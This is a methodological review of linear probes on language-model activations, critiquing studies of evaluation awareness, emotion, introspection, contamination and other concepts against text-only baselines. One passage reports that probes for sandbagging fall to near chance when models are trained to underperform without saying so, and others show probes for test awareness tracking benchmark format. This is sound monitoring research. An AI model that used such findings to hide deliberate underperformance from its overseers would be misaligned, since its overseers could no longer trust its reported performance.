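A gap that survives is therefore evidence of something beyond z, although it could also come from a nonlinear trace of z. If the gap disappears, that is evidence against a separate representation only if the correlation is modest. At a correlation of 0.99, a separate representation would lose 98% of its gap, and a probe could easily miss the remaining 2%. The correlation is 1 in the design of Sahoo and colleagues.

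### Written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues offer more evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. They wrote a short description of each kind of reasoning and used the model's last-layer activations to find which description each response resembled most. The closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time, which they describe as only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance.

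With 750 responses, however, the standard error at chance is 1.7 percentage points, so the result is more than five standard errors above chance. According to the paper's methods section, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. By that criterion, the result counts against the paper's conclusion. But it isn't strong evidence that the model adapts, because answers to science questions and logic puzzles also differ in vocabulary, which could affect their similarity to the descriptions.

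The other evidence comes from steering. The researchers took the direction from the mean activation of one kind of reasoning to that of another and added it to the activations at layer 32 while the model answered. They did this on at most 15 tasks that the model had previously got wrong. The model now answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same strength. The reported p-value is

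p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

which corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the targeted one.

This test could detect only a very large effect. If there were 15 tasks, 40.0% is six correct answers. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction needed a larger effect than all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that the direction plays no role in reasoning.

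### Separating test prompts from benchmark format

A better design creates the combinations that are missing from the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Studies of this ability often train probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe may detect the layout.

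Devbunova varied the two properties separately. The evaluation prompts were standard benchmark questions and the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. The deployment prompts were real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and versions that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. A standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and real user requests, and a paired probe was trained on all four types. This table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

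| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format in all four rows. If Devbunova had computed an AUROC for the MuTual turns against the rewritten requests, it could have been at most about 0.055, because the probe classified nearly every rewritten request as evaluation and no MuTual turn as evaluation. The same probe separated its training categories almost perfectly.

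Neither length nor formal language explains the result. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the user requests, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova selected requests to match the questions' distribution of lengths. When the language model rewrote the requests in an academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

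The rewriting model had accidentally filled in answers in some of the first rewrites, which hid part of the effect. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, but 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

The paired probe's results are harder to interpret because source still coincides with the label. Every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT request and every evaluation prompt came from one of four benchmarks, so the probe may have learned what ShareGPT requests are about. Devbunova concludes instead that it learned the underlying concept, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context.

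Another of Devbunova's tests supports this suspicion. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to evaluate model safety. The paired probe classified none of their 920 prompts as evaluation. A general probe for evaluation context should have detected some of them, unless the model itself can't recognise these requests as tests.

Devbunova claims that the standard training setup fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The experiment covers one model, but it is strong evidence against the standard probe because, unlike in the experiment on reasoning, the concept and the nuisance feature predicted opposite results, and the probe's results matched the nuisance feature's prediction.

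### Removing the textual evidence

For some behaviours, the words alone are almost enough to predict the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs detected toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. A system prompt or the model's own written reasoning can reveal these behaviours to a reader. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

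The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it.

| Behaviour | AUROC with textual evidence | AUROC on models that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The separation for sandbagging, calculated with the formula from the first section, fell from about 1.7 standard deviations to less than 0.1. The probe was therefore close to useless when the model's output didn't state what the model was doing, which is when a user would want the probe to work.

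### How the wording of the contrast changes the direction

Even when researchers hold the task fixed, they have to choose words to mark the difference they care about. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied how that choice affects probes for evaluation awareness. The method computes the mean activation for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that describe ordinary use, then scores other prompts along the direction given by the difference between the two means.

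Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use. One describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and another describes a private chat that nobody is recording. Noël paired each test description with each ordinary-use description, which gave 36 pairs, and placed them around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

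The directions therefore depend heavily on wording, but they partly overlap. About 27% of their variance was common to all 36 pairs, and most of the rest was specific to one of the two descriptions. The common part could be a representation of being tested, or it could reflect vocabulary that all the test descriptions share.

This affects comparisons between models. For each pair of descriptions, Noël computed the correlation between the score and model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Changing only the description of ordinary use could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

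Correlations over four points are usually unreliable, so Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test items. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which suggests that they mostly reflect the wording, not the choice of items. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations, though the size of the effect varied between families.

Wording can also change the concept under test. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) used pairs of texts for 17 concepts and asked 31 people to check them. None of the ten pairs for moral valence was sound. They contrasted opposite moral judgements, so both texts expressed moral valence when only one should have. According to the paper, a probe separates such pairs perfectly, and only human checking reveals the mistake.

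### Why random directions average 0.5

An earlier section described random directions as a weak control for probes. Two papers from August 2026 appear to disagree about how well they perform. Noël reports that arbitrary directions separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a mean AUROC of 0.599, while *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports an average of about 0.5 for random directions.

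The difference in the averages comes from how the papers treat the sign of a direction. Reversing a direction u reverses the order of all the scores, so every win for a positive text becomes a loss. Therefore

AUROC(u) + AUROC(−u) = 1

A direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn at random, so the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5, however different the two sets of texts are. If every random direction had an AUROC of either 0.9 or 0.1, the average would still be 0.5.

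*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* averaged the AUROC of random directions over ten seeds, without orienting the directions. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, and their AUROCs sum to 1, so the expected average is 0.5 whatever the model encodes. The paper's average of 0.5 therefore doesn't support its conclusion that the separation is specific to its probe direction. Noël's main statistic uses |AUROC − 0.5|, which ignores the sign. Arbitrary directions can average 0.599 only under a convention of this kind.

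Ignoring the sign biases the result upward, because it can never fall below 0.5. With 400 test items, split evenly, directions that carried no information would average about 0.52. Noël's figure is well above that, so arbitrary directions did separate the two sets of prompts to some extent.

Noël explains this with a short calculation. Let δ be the difference between the two mean activations and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. In d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared distance |δ|² and 1/d of the total variance tr(Σ). The dimension cancels, leaving

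d'² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

where d' is the separation along the random direction. In the earlier example of two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is 1/64. For Noël's activations, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.570, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1/16. The observed 0.599 is higher still, and Noël presents the formula only as an order-of-magnitude account.

Differences between the texts help explain why the ratio is so large. Noël's test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts are real user requests. A classifier that counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. A difference that affects so much of the text can shift the mean activation so far that even an arbitrary direction captures some of the shift.

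### Using the spread of random directions

The spread of the AUROCs is informative, even though their average is not. With 100 texts of each kind, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the AUROCs of uninformative directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and those of directions as informative as Noël's would have one of about 0.12. The paper describes its results as tightly concentrated around 0.5, which fits the smaller standard deviation better and gives its conclusion some support. The two papers also used different prompts and token positions, so arbitrary directions may really have been less informative in one than in the other.

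*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares its probe with ten random directions on 120 held-out prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814, while the random directions had a mean of 0.476 and a spread of 0.102. On a test set of that size, if it is evenly split, uninformative directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The observed spread is about twice as large, so some of the random directions probably separated the prompts, although ten is a small sample. The probe was still more than three standard deviations above their mean.

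A fairer control would use the training texts to choose the sign of each random direction, since training also sets the sign of a probe. The researcher could then compare the probe's held-out score with the distribution of scores from the random directions. Even this control would not identify a probe that had learned to detect length or layout.

Noël also uses a harder control, which keeps the whole procedure and removes only its meaning. Archit Manek had released directions based on 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letters swapped. The original method averages the differences between the two versions. The control reverses a random selection of those differences before averaging:

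d(s) = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, and each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The direction still comes from real activations, but it no longer points consistently from one kind of answer to the other.

Noël tested four models with two prompt formats each, and these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They scored higher than the published direction in two of the eight cases, both with Qwen2.5-7B. Its published direction scored 0.190 away from an AUROC of 0.5, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 away with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model's published direction beat the meaningless ones by two standard deviations with both formats.

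This is partly because each score is the highest over all the layers compared, which raises the control's score as well as the real one. Comparing the published 0.190 with zero would greatly overestimate the evidence. Noël's results don't show that the models fail to represent that they are being tested, and the paper explicitly limits its claim to the method of measurement.

### Matched and unmatched passages in PoolBench

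If differences in format, source or wording explain many high scores, probes should score lower on closely matched texts. *PoolBench* partly tests this across 17 concepts and three models, although it was designed to compare ways of combining a passage's token activations into one vector. Its probes scored near 1.0 on some concepts and near chance on others.

The benchmark gets its negative examples in two ways. For seven concepts, it rewrites the positive passage by rule, removing or replacing the words that mark the concept, and keeps the two versions within 25 tokens of the same length. For the other ten, it takes negatives from different sources. Sorting the concepts by method and score shows a clear pattern.

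| Probe AUROC | Negatives from other sources | Negatives rewritten from the same passage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Academic tone, bureaucratic style, code documentation, depression, narrative, planning | None |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | Toxicity, deference, film-review sentiment, numerical precision | Frustration, conditionality |
| Near chance | None | Causation, contrast, legal formality, hedging, negation density |

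The six highest-scoring concepts all have unmatched negatives, and the five lowest-scoring concepts all have matched ones. *PoolBench* attributes the low scores to limits in how the models represent syntactic concepts. The table would fit equally well if probes did well because the two sets of passages came from different sources. The type of concept and the method of matching vary together too closely to tell which affects the scores.

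Neither explanation is complete. Frustration and conditionality scored above 0.70 with matched passages, so matching doesn't always bring a probe down to chance. The near-chance scores are also surprising, because the rewriting rules delete particular words, and a classifier that counted those words would probably separate the passages well. Since the probes could not, an obvious difference between texts evidently doesn't always produce a high probe score.

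Averaging may partly explain the near-chance scores, since a few changed words have little effect on the mean of several hundred activations. But for four of the five concepts, a method that gives more weight to influential tokens also stayed near chance. The cross-validation folds may also matter, because putting a passage and its rewritten version in different folds can lower the score, as explained in the previous section.

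Swapping the two methods would help settle the question. A researcher could rewrite academic passages in plain language, keeping their content, and test whether probes still detect academic tone. For causation, the researcher could take the negatives from unrelated sources. If the score for academic tone fell sharply and the score for causation rose towards 1.0, the original pattern would mostly reflect how the benchmark chose its texts.

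## Measuring what the text alone gives away

If format or wording can produce a perfect probe score, an obvious control is to measure how well a classifier does without the model's computation, and to attribute to the model only the probe's improvement over that baseline. Researchers use several controls of this kind, which rule out different explanations, but none fully justifies concluding from a high score that the model encodes the concept.

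### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a score comes from the probe itself. It studies labels for single words, such as part of speech, which a probe can predict by memorising each word's usual label. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training texts, the probe can label it a verb everywhere without using anything the network has computed about the sentence.

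A control task measures this ability to memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech:

1. Give every distinct word a random tag, so that "walk" might become a pronoun.
2. Relabel the whole corpus with these tags, so that "walk" has the same random tag wherever it appears.

In the control task, each word gets a random tag that has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe's selectivity is 26 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network.

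Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, so considering selectivity could change how the layers compare.

Pimentel and colleagues object that nothing can outperform a lookup table on a control task. The table gives each word the tag it had in training and gives new words the most common tag. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 20% of the test set, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.80, or 96%. A task that a lookup table solves this well doesn't resemble ordinary language.

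*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a randomly weighted one, control accuracy fell substantially for all three of their probing methods. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations too, so subtracting it may remove some of what the network contributes.

### Why random labels miss a difference between texts

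Control tasks make sense for single words because words recur. Whole texts usually appear only once, so a probe trained on random labels averages an AUROC of 0.5 on held-out texts. Selectivity is then the AUROC on the real labels minus 0.5, which adds no information beyond that AUROC.

Random labels therefore have the same limitation as the permutation tests described earlier. They can reveal that a probe is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels, but not that it relies on a superficial difference between the categories' texts. If every text in one category contained exclamation marks and no text in the other did, a probe that detected only exclamation marks would have a selectivity of 0.5, the highest possible.

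Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to classify simple sentences by whether their adjective was positive or negative. No test adjective appeared in the training sentences. Accuracy was already 1.000 at layer 0, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not processed any context. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors, so using different adjectives for training and testing did not stop the probe from classifying by vocabulary.

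Selectivity did not reveal the problem. Its peak of 0.73 is also suspiciously high. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the control must have scored 0.27 or less, although chance was 0.50. Part of the apparent selectivity probably came from how the labels happened to fall when Leung shuffled them.

### Classifiers that have only the words

A more direct control is to train a classifier on the text. The simplest version, bag-of-words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives more weight to words frequent in one text but rare in the collection. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to these numbers, using the same labels and folds as the probe.

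A high score means that the label can be predicted from vocabulary. The text may still reveal the label when the score is low, because the classifier uses only some of the text's features. Word counts, for example, leave out layout and sentence structure, although counts of word or character sequences recover some of that information. The classifier can also use embeddings, vectors that a separate model produces for whole sentences, which can capture topic and paraphrase as well as particular words.

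More sophisticated features don't always make a stronger baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studied questions labelled with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks by how demanding they are. TF-IDF identified the level with 73% accuracy and sentence embeddings with 62%, where chance was 16.7%. Using only the embeddings would have underestimated how well the level can be predicted from the text alone. It is safer to try several baselines and compare the probe with the best.

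Sometimes a single text feature can separate two categories almost as well as a probe does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a question fell before or after a model's training cutoff. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but text features alone reached 94.0% to 95.2%, mainly because the questions mentioned years. The paper sensibly treats this result as a check on its materials, not as evidence about the model's internal states.

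A probe that beats a text-only classifier overall can still do worse on individual categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified passages of written reasoning by the operation they performed. Probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. But the text-only classifier did slightly better on decomposition (breaking a problem into parts), because models use stock phrases when they do this.

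To make the comparison fair, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends baselines that are fitted to the same training data as the probe and compared with it on the same test items. The paper used a probe to predict which physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11, but it beat a simple predictor fitted to the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's output by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. With 135 families of questions, the study couldn't tell which of those two was better. Keeman compared emotion probes with ready-made text tools, which weren't fitted to the same training data.

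### Forty-five pairs of emotions

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) applied text baselines to this kind of pairwise test in *From Encoding to Generation*. They took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions from the crowdsourced dataset EmpatheticDialogues, ran them through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and averaged the activations over each text's tokens.

They first trained classifiers to choose among all ten emotions:

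| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe outperforms the shuffled-label control by 53 points and TF-IDF by 9 points, so words alone account for more than four fifths of its accuracy above chance. The remaining 9 points are unlikely to be luck, because they amount to more than three standard errors on the test set of 800 texts.

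The researchers then trained a separate probe and TF-IDF classifier for each of the 45 pairs of emotions. They report results for seven pairs, as accuracies rather than AUROCs. The last two columns below give these accuracies as separations in standard deviations, using the formula from the first section.

| Pair | Hidden state | TF-IDF | Separation, hidden state | Separation, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
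| Afraid–terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Angry–furious | 60.9% | 57.2% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Devastated–sad | 75.5% | 66.7% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Sad–hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Furious–grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Angry–lonely | 98.3% | 91.7% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Lonely–furious | 98.8% | 92.7% | 4.5 | 2.9 |

The probe scores highest where the words alone already separate the categories well. For "afraid" and "terrified", where a fine-grained representation of emotion would be most useful, using the hidden state gives no improvement over the words alone. The labels themselves may be unreliable, so this doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation. In one description labelled "terrified", the writer reports only that a tornado came through their area last week, which many readers would label "afraid".

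The table also shows how the ceiling distorts a comparison with text. The hidden state adds more percentage points for devastated and sad than for lonely and furious, but in standard deviations it adds 0.5 for the first pair and 1.6 for the second. On the AUROC scale, the lonely–furious gain would be about 0.02, from 0.98 to 0.999. If both classifiers scored 1.0, the measured gain would be zero however much the model had added.

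When a probe and TF-IDF both reach 1.0 on an easy dataset, training them on fewer texts could still reveal a difference in how much data each needs. On Bollepally and colleagues' harder ten-way task, the probe reached 58.7% with 80 texts per emotion, already better than TF-IDF with 320.

It is less clear what the 9-point gain consists of. It probably comes from context rather than from knowledge of word meanings. A probe on the input embeddings can use the similarity between "livid" and "furious", while a TF-IDF classifier can't use "livid" unless the word appears in its training texts, yet the probe did no better than TF-IDF. But context includes the situation as well as the emotion. In the paper's examples, the lonely writer has a boyfriend out of town and the furious one has a dented car. A model that represented absent partners and damaged property, but not loneliness or fury, could produce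 a similar gain.

### Wording that points the wrong way

Subtracting a text baseline is unnecessary if the text points to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes this way. They wanted to know whether activations show what a user's request would require of an AI system, before the system writes anything. They labelled each request on three yes-or-no properties:

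- Source: does the answer need information from outside?
- Transformation: does it need calculation or reasoning?
- World Effect: does it change something, for example by making a booking?

Probes were trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 920 ordinary ones and 220 deceptive ones. In one deceptive request, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

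The researchers gave the same training data to a bag-of-words classifier, a classifier that used word and character sequences, and one that used sentence embeddings from another model, E5. A prediction counted as correct only if all three properties were right, so chance was 12.5%.

| | Ordinary requests | Deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, four models | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
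| Text-only classifiers | 83.3% to 86.0% | 35.9% to 38.6% |

The probes beat the best text-only classifier by at least 6.5 points on ordinary requests and by about 20 points or more on deceptive ones, so they must have used something that the three text classifiers missed. But the probes also scored more than 30 points lower on deceptive requests than on ordinary ones. Either they partly relied on the same misleading cues as the text classifiers, or the deceptive requests were harder for other reasons.

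The result is strongest for World Effect, where the Llama probe scored 97.3% on deceptive requests and the best text classifier scored 79.5%. But the labels for that property depend on the literal verbs in the request, so "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one. A probe that picked out the main command would do well without representing the consequences of the request. For Source, the probe beat the best text classifier by only six requests out of 77.

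Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out every stylistic shortcut. Language models wrote and screened the deceptive requests and may have left patterns in the text.

### The input layer as a baseline

A probe on layer 0 is also a text baseline, because the vectors there don't yet reflect context. Averaging them over a text gives a bag of words in which words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The average has the same number of dimensions as the later layers' vectors, so it is a fairer baseline than thousands of word counts.

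The averaging matters because a study may probe only the last token of prompts that all end with the same template, as in the reasoning experiment of the previous section. The layer-0 baseline is then at chance by construction, however much the text reveals.

Leung's second experiment shows a better use of the input layer. The sentences again contained positive or negative adjectives, but some adjectives were negated, so "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. This is the XOR pattern from an earlier section, which no weighted sum of the words can solve. Accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0, rose to 0.88 by layer 5 and reached 1.000 at layer 8.

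Both experiments produced perfect scores, but only the second required the network to combine words. Even the second result doesn't show that the model represents overall sentiment, because networks can also make meaningless XOR combinations decodable, as the "Alice" and "not" experiment showed.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used input-layer probes to test the stronger claim that a model can monitor its own internal states. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's activations, put labelled examples in a prompt, and found that the model could predict the labels of new texts, which they took as evidence for this claim.

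Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the averaged layer-0 vectors of the same texts. With the same number of examples, the probes predicted as well as the models or better. A model could therefore have succeeded by using regularities in the texts, without access to its later activations.

A study of how models handle conflicts between information learned in training and claims in the prompt found the same thing. Its labels had three grades, based on how strongly a model's activations favoured the learned answer or the one in the prompt. The input-layer probes received only the vectors for two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

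| Label | Model's own predictions | Input-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, claimed answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claimed answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels of texts about everyday moral behaviour before fitting the direction whose scores the model had to predict. The direction no longer tracked anything obvious in the texts, but it still gave each text a score that a model with access to its own activations could in principle predict. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This suggests that its original success came from the meaning of the texts, although an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

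The researchers argue that success on these tasks isn't evidence of introspection, because a simpler method with access only to the input does just as well. They don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect. The same reasoning applies to an emotion probe that performs only as well as a word counter.

### Matched and identical texts

A researcher can try to remove textual cues to the category instead of measuring them, as Keeman did by pairing each emotional vignette with a matched neutral version. The researcher can then use a text-only classifier to check that the matching worked. If the classifier scores near 0.5, the features it uses can't explain a high probe score.

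If matching made the texts in the two categories identical, an unmodified network would produce the same activations for both, and a probe would score exactly 0.5. A concept that exists only in the text, such as the emotion of a story, can't vary while the text stays fixed. Identical texts can be used only when the difference comes from somewhere else, such as the network's weights or a direct change to its activations.

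Bersia and Gaintseva controlled the response text in some of their tests on secret words, and the probes were still more than 98% accurate. This rules out the response text as an explanation, but not the checkpoint signatures described earlier.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) instead added directions associated with pain, sadness and fear to the activations of three models during neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The models almost never named pain, but a probe on the activations just before the model's report separated pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%.

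Part of this difference could come from the text, because the added directions also changed what the models wrote. To test this, Ferrara gave the models the same altered transcripts without adding any direction. Probes on these activations scored between 58% and 77% with whole tasks held out of training, so the text explained some of the difference, but much less than all of it.

Ferrara also trained small adapters, which change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it, to report the added state. After training on 80 tasks, the adapted models named the right emotion on all 40 held-out tasks, while the unadapted models did so on none. The transcripts were identical in every condition, so no text classifier could have done better than chance, and the information must have been in the activations.

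This controls for the text about as completely as possible. But Ferrara added one vector to the pain trials and another to the sadness trials, which pushes their activations apart whatever the vectors represent. The probes could also recognise trials with random vectors, as part of a five-way test on which they scored 94% to 99.7%. Perfect separation shows that a trace of the added vector reached the report position, but not whether that vector represents pain.

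Ferrara's study also shows that a text baseline can miss much of the evidence in the text if it relies on asking models about themselves. When models had to describe their own state from their altered text alone, they named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials at the highest dose. An unmodified model that read the altered answers as someone else's writing found pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model wrote them.

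### Braun's test of excess separability

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) examines the effect of correcting for text differences afterwards when testing for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A probe might detect contamination by separating suspect questions from reference questions that the model can't have seen. But it will also separate them if they differ only in topic or style.

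Braun therefore starts with a requirement on the texts. If the model were uncontaminated, someone who had only the text of a question should do no better than chance at deciding which set it came from. There are three ways to meet this requirement:

- Randomly choose which questions go into the training data. This satisfies the requirement exactly, but the researcher has to control the training.
- Commission new questions that closely match the old ones. GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems modelled on the benchmark GSM8K, is an example.
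- Use the training and validation parts of one corpus, if both come from the same distribution.

Two common designs fail. One compares texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, which describe different events. The other takes the two sets of texts from different sources, which is also how many concept datasets are built.

Braun checks the requirement with a text-only classifier that combines averaged input embeddings, short character sequences, surface features such as length and punctuation, and word-probability statistics from another model. On WikiMIA, a dataset split by date, its balanced accuracy was about 0.86. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text corpus, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

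The difference in texts also matters for the probe. An earlier activation probe that Braun discusses had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had randomly chosen which questions to include in training. The models and the amount of exposure also differed, so the texts may not explain the whole drop.

#### Why subtracting the baseline fails

The obvious correction is to subtract the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's. Braun calls the result excess separability:

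Δ(layer) = accuracy of the probe at that layer − accuracy of the text classifier

In simulations without contamination, this correction's false-positive rate depended on the size of the text classifier. The test based on the largest excess gave a false positive 3% of the time with 96 text features and 98.8% of the time with 1,200. The texts were equally distinct in both cases, but the larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so held-out accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. Subtracting the lower accuracy left a larger excess, which was then attributed to the model.

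This concern applies to any comparison with TF-IDF, which often has thousands of features. It applies less to the emotion study, whose input-layer baseline had the same number of dimensions as its main probe and scored almost exactly the same as TF-IDF.

Braun's alternative looks at how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. It multiplies the accuracy at each layer by a weight, with weights that sum to zero. Subtracting the same text baseline at every layer then makes no difference, because the baseline cancels:

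Σ w × (probe accuracy − baseline) = Σ w × probe accuracy

This assumes that text differences are equally easy to detect at every layer. Braun tests the assumption with a placebo comparison, dividing reference questions, none of which the model has seen, into two groups that differ in some surface feature. Braun chooses the division so that the groups are about as separable at layer 0 as the suspect and reference sets. Any pattern across layers in this comparison must come from the text, and Braun subtracts it layer by layer.

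The assumption was wrong. In two small Pythia models, the accuracy of Braun's placebo on WikiMIA varied across layers by 12.6 points in one and 29.1 in the other. On the well-matched Pile texts, it varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points. A difference in surface features can therefore produce a 20-point rise in a probe's accuracy between the input and the middle layers, which a researcher might mistake for evidence that the network was building a representation of the concept.

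#### How the correction changed a result

Braun then tested models whose developers had put a random selection of questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data. The text-only classifier scored 0.508 to 0.515, which confirmed that the sets were well matched. Braun ran four tests, combining questions the model had seen 7 or 50 times with either the full question record or the question alone. One test gave p = 0.0075, which looked like evidence that the probe had detected contamination.

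The p-value was calculated as if the placebo correction were exact, but the correction was an estimate that depended on how the method happened to divide the reference questions. Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds. In the test with the low p-value, the correction's standard deviation across these seeds was 1.31 times that of the shuffled-label results used to judge significance.

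The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the original. If the errors are normally distributed, a p-value of 0.0075 means the result lies 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, which corresponds to p = 0.07. Braun's calculation, which adds the extra variation to the shuffled results, gives p = 0.0745.

There were other reasons to doubt the significant result. It came from questions the model had seen 7 times, while neither test with 50 repetitions was significant. The effects in the two tests with 7 repetitions were also in opposite directions. Without the placebo correction, the result was not significant.

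Braun still considers the correction necessary in general, because text differences don't have the same effect at every layer. But it arguably wasn't needed in this experiment. Random selection had already made the two sets interchangeable, so an ordinary permutation test would have been valid. The correction had almost no bias to remove and mainly added noise. On WikiMIA, where the bias was large, Braun's protocol gives no verdict because the texts are too different.

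Matching texts beforehand is safer than correcting afterwards, because a correction is most reliable when there is little to correct. When the texts differ greatly, the result depends on whether the researcher has measured the right features and how precisely. In the experiment on kinds of reasoning, which is the extreme case, regressing out the source would also have removed any representation of the concept. However, a researcher may need to write or commission hundreds of texts to match them, and the texts may still differ in features the researcher didn't think to match.

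### When the baseline also encodes the concept

If a text baseline matches the probe, that doesn't show that either model lacks the concept, because both may encode it. For example, a sentence-embedding model may separate angry texts from sad ones as well as the probe does because it also represents anger.

Braun acknowledges a version of this problem. The text-only classifier includes statistics from a second language model. If that model had also been trained on the suspect questions, its statistics would contain the signal the test is meant to detect, and subtracting them would hide real contamination. Braun accepts this risk, preferring an overly cautious test to one that produces false alarms. But a missed representation is also an error when the goal is to find out whether a concept is present.

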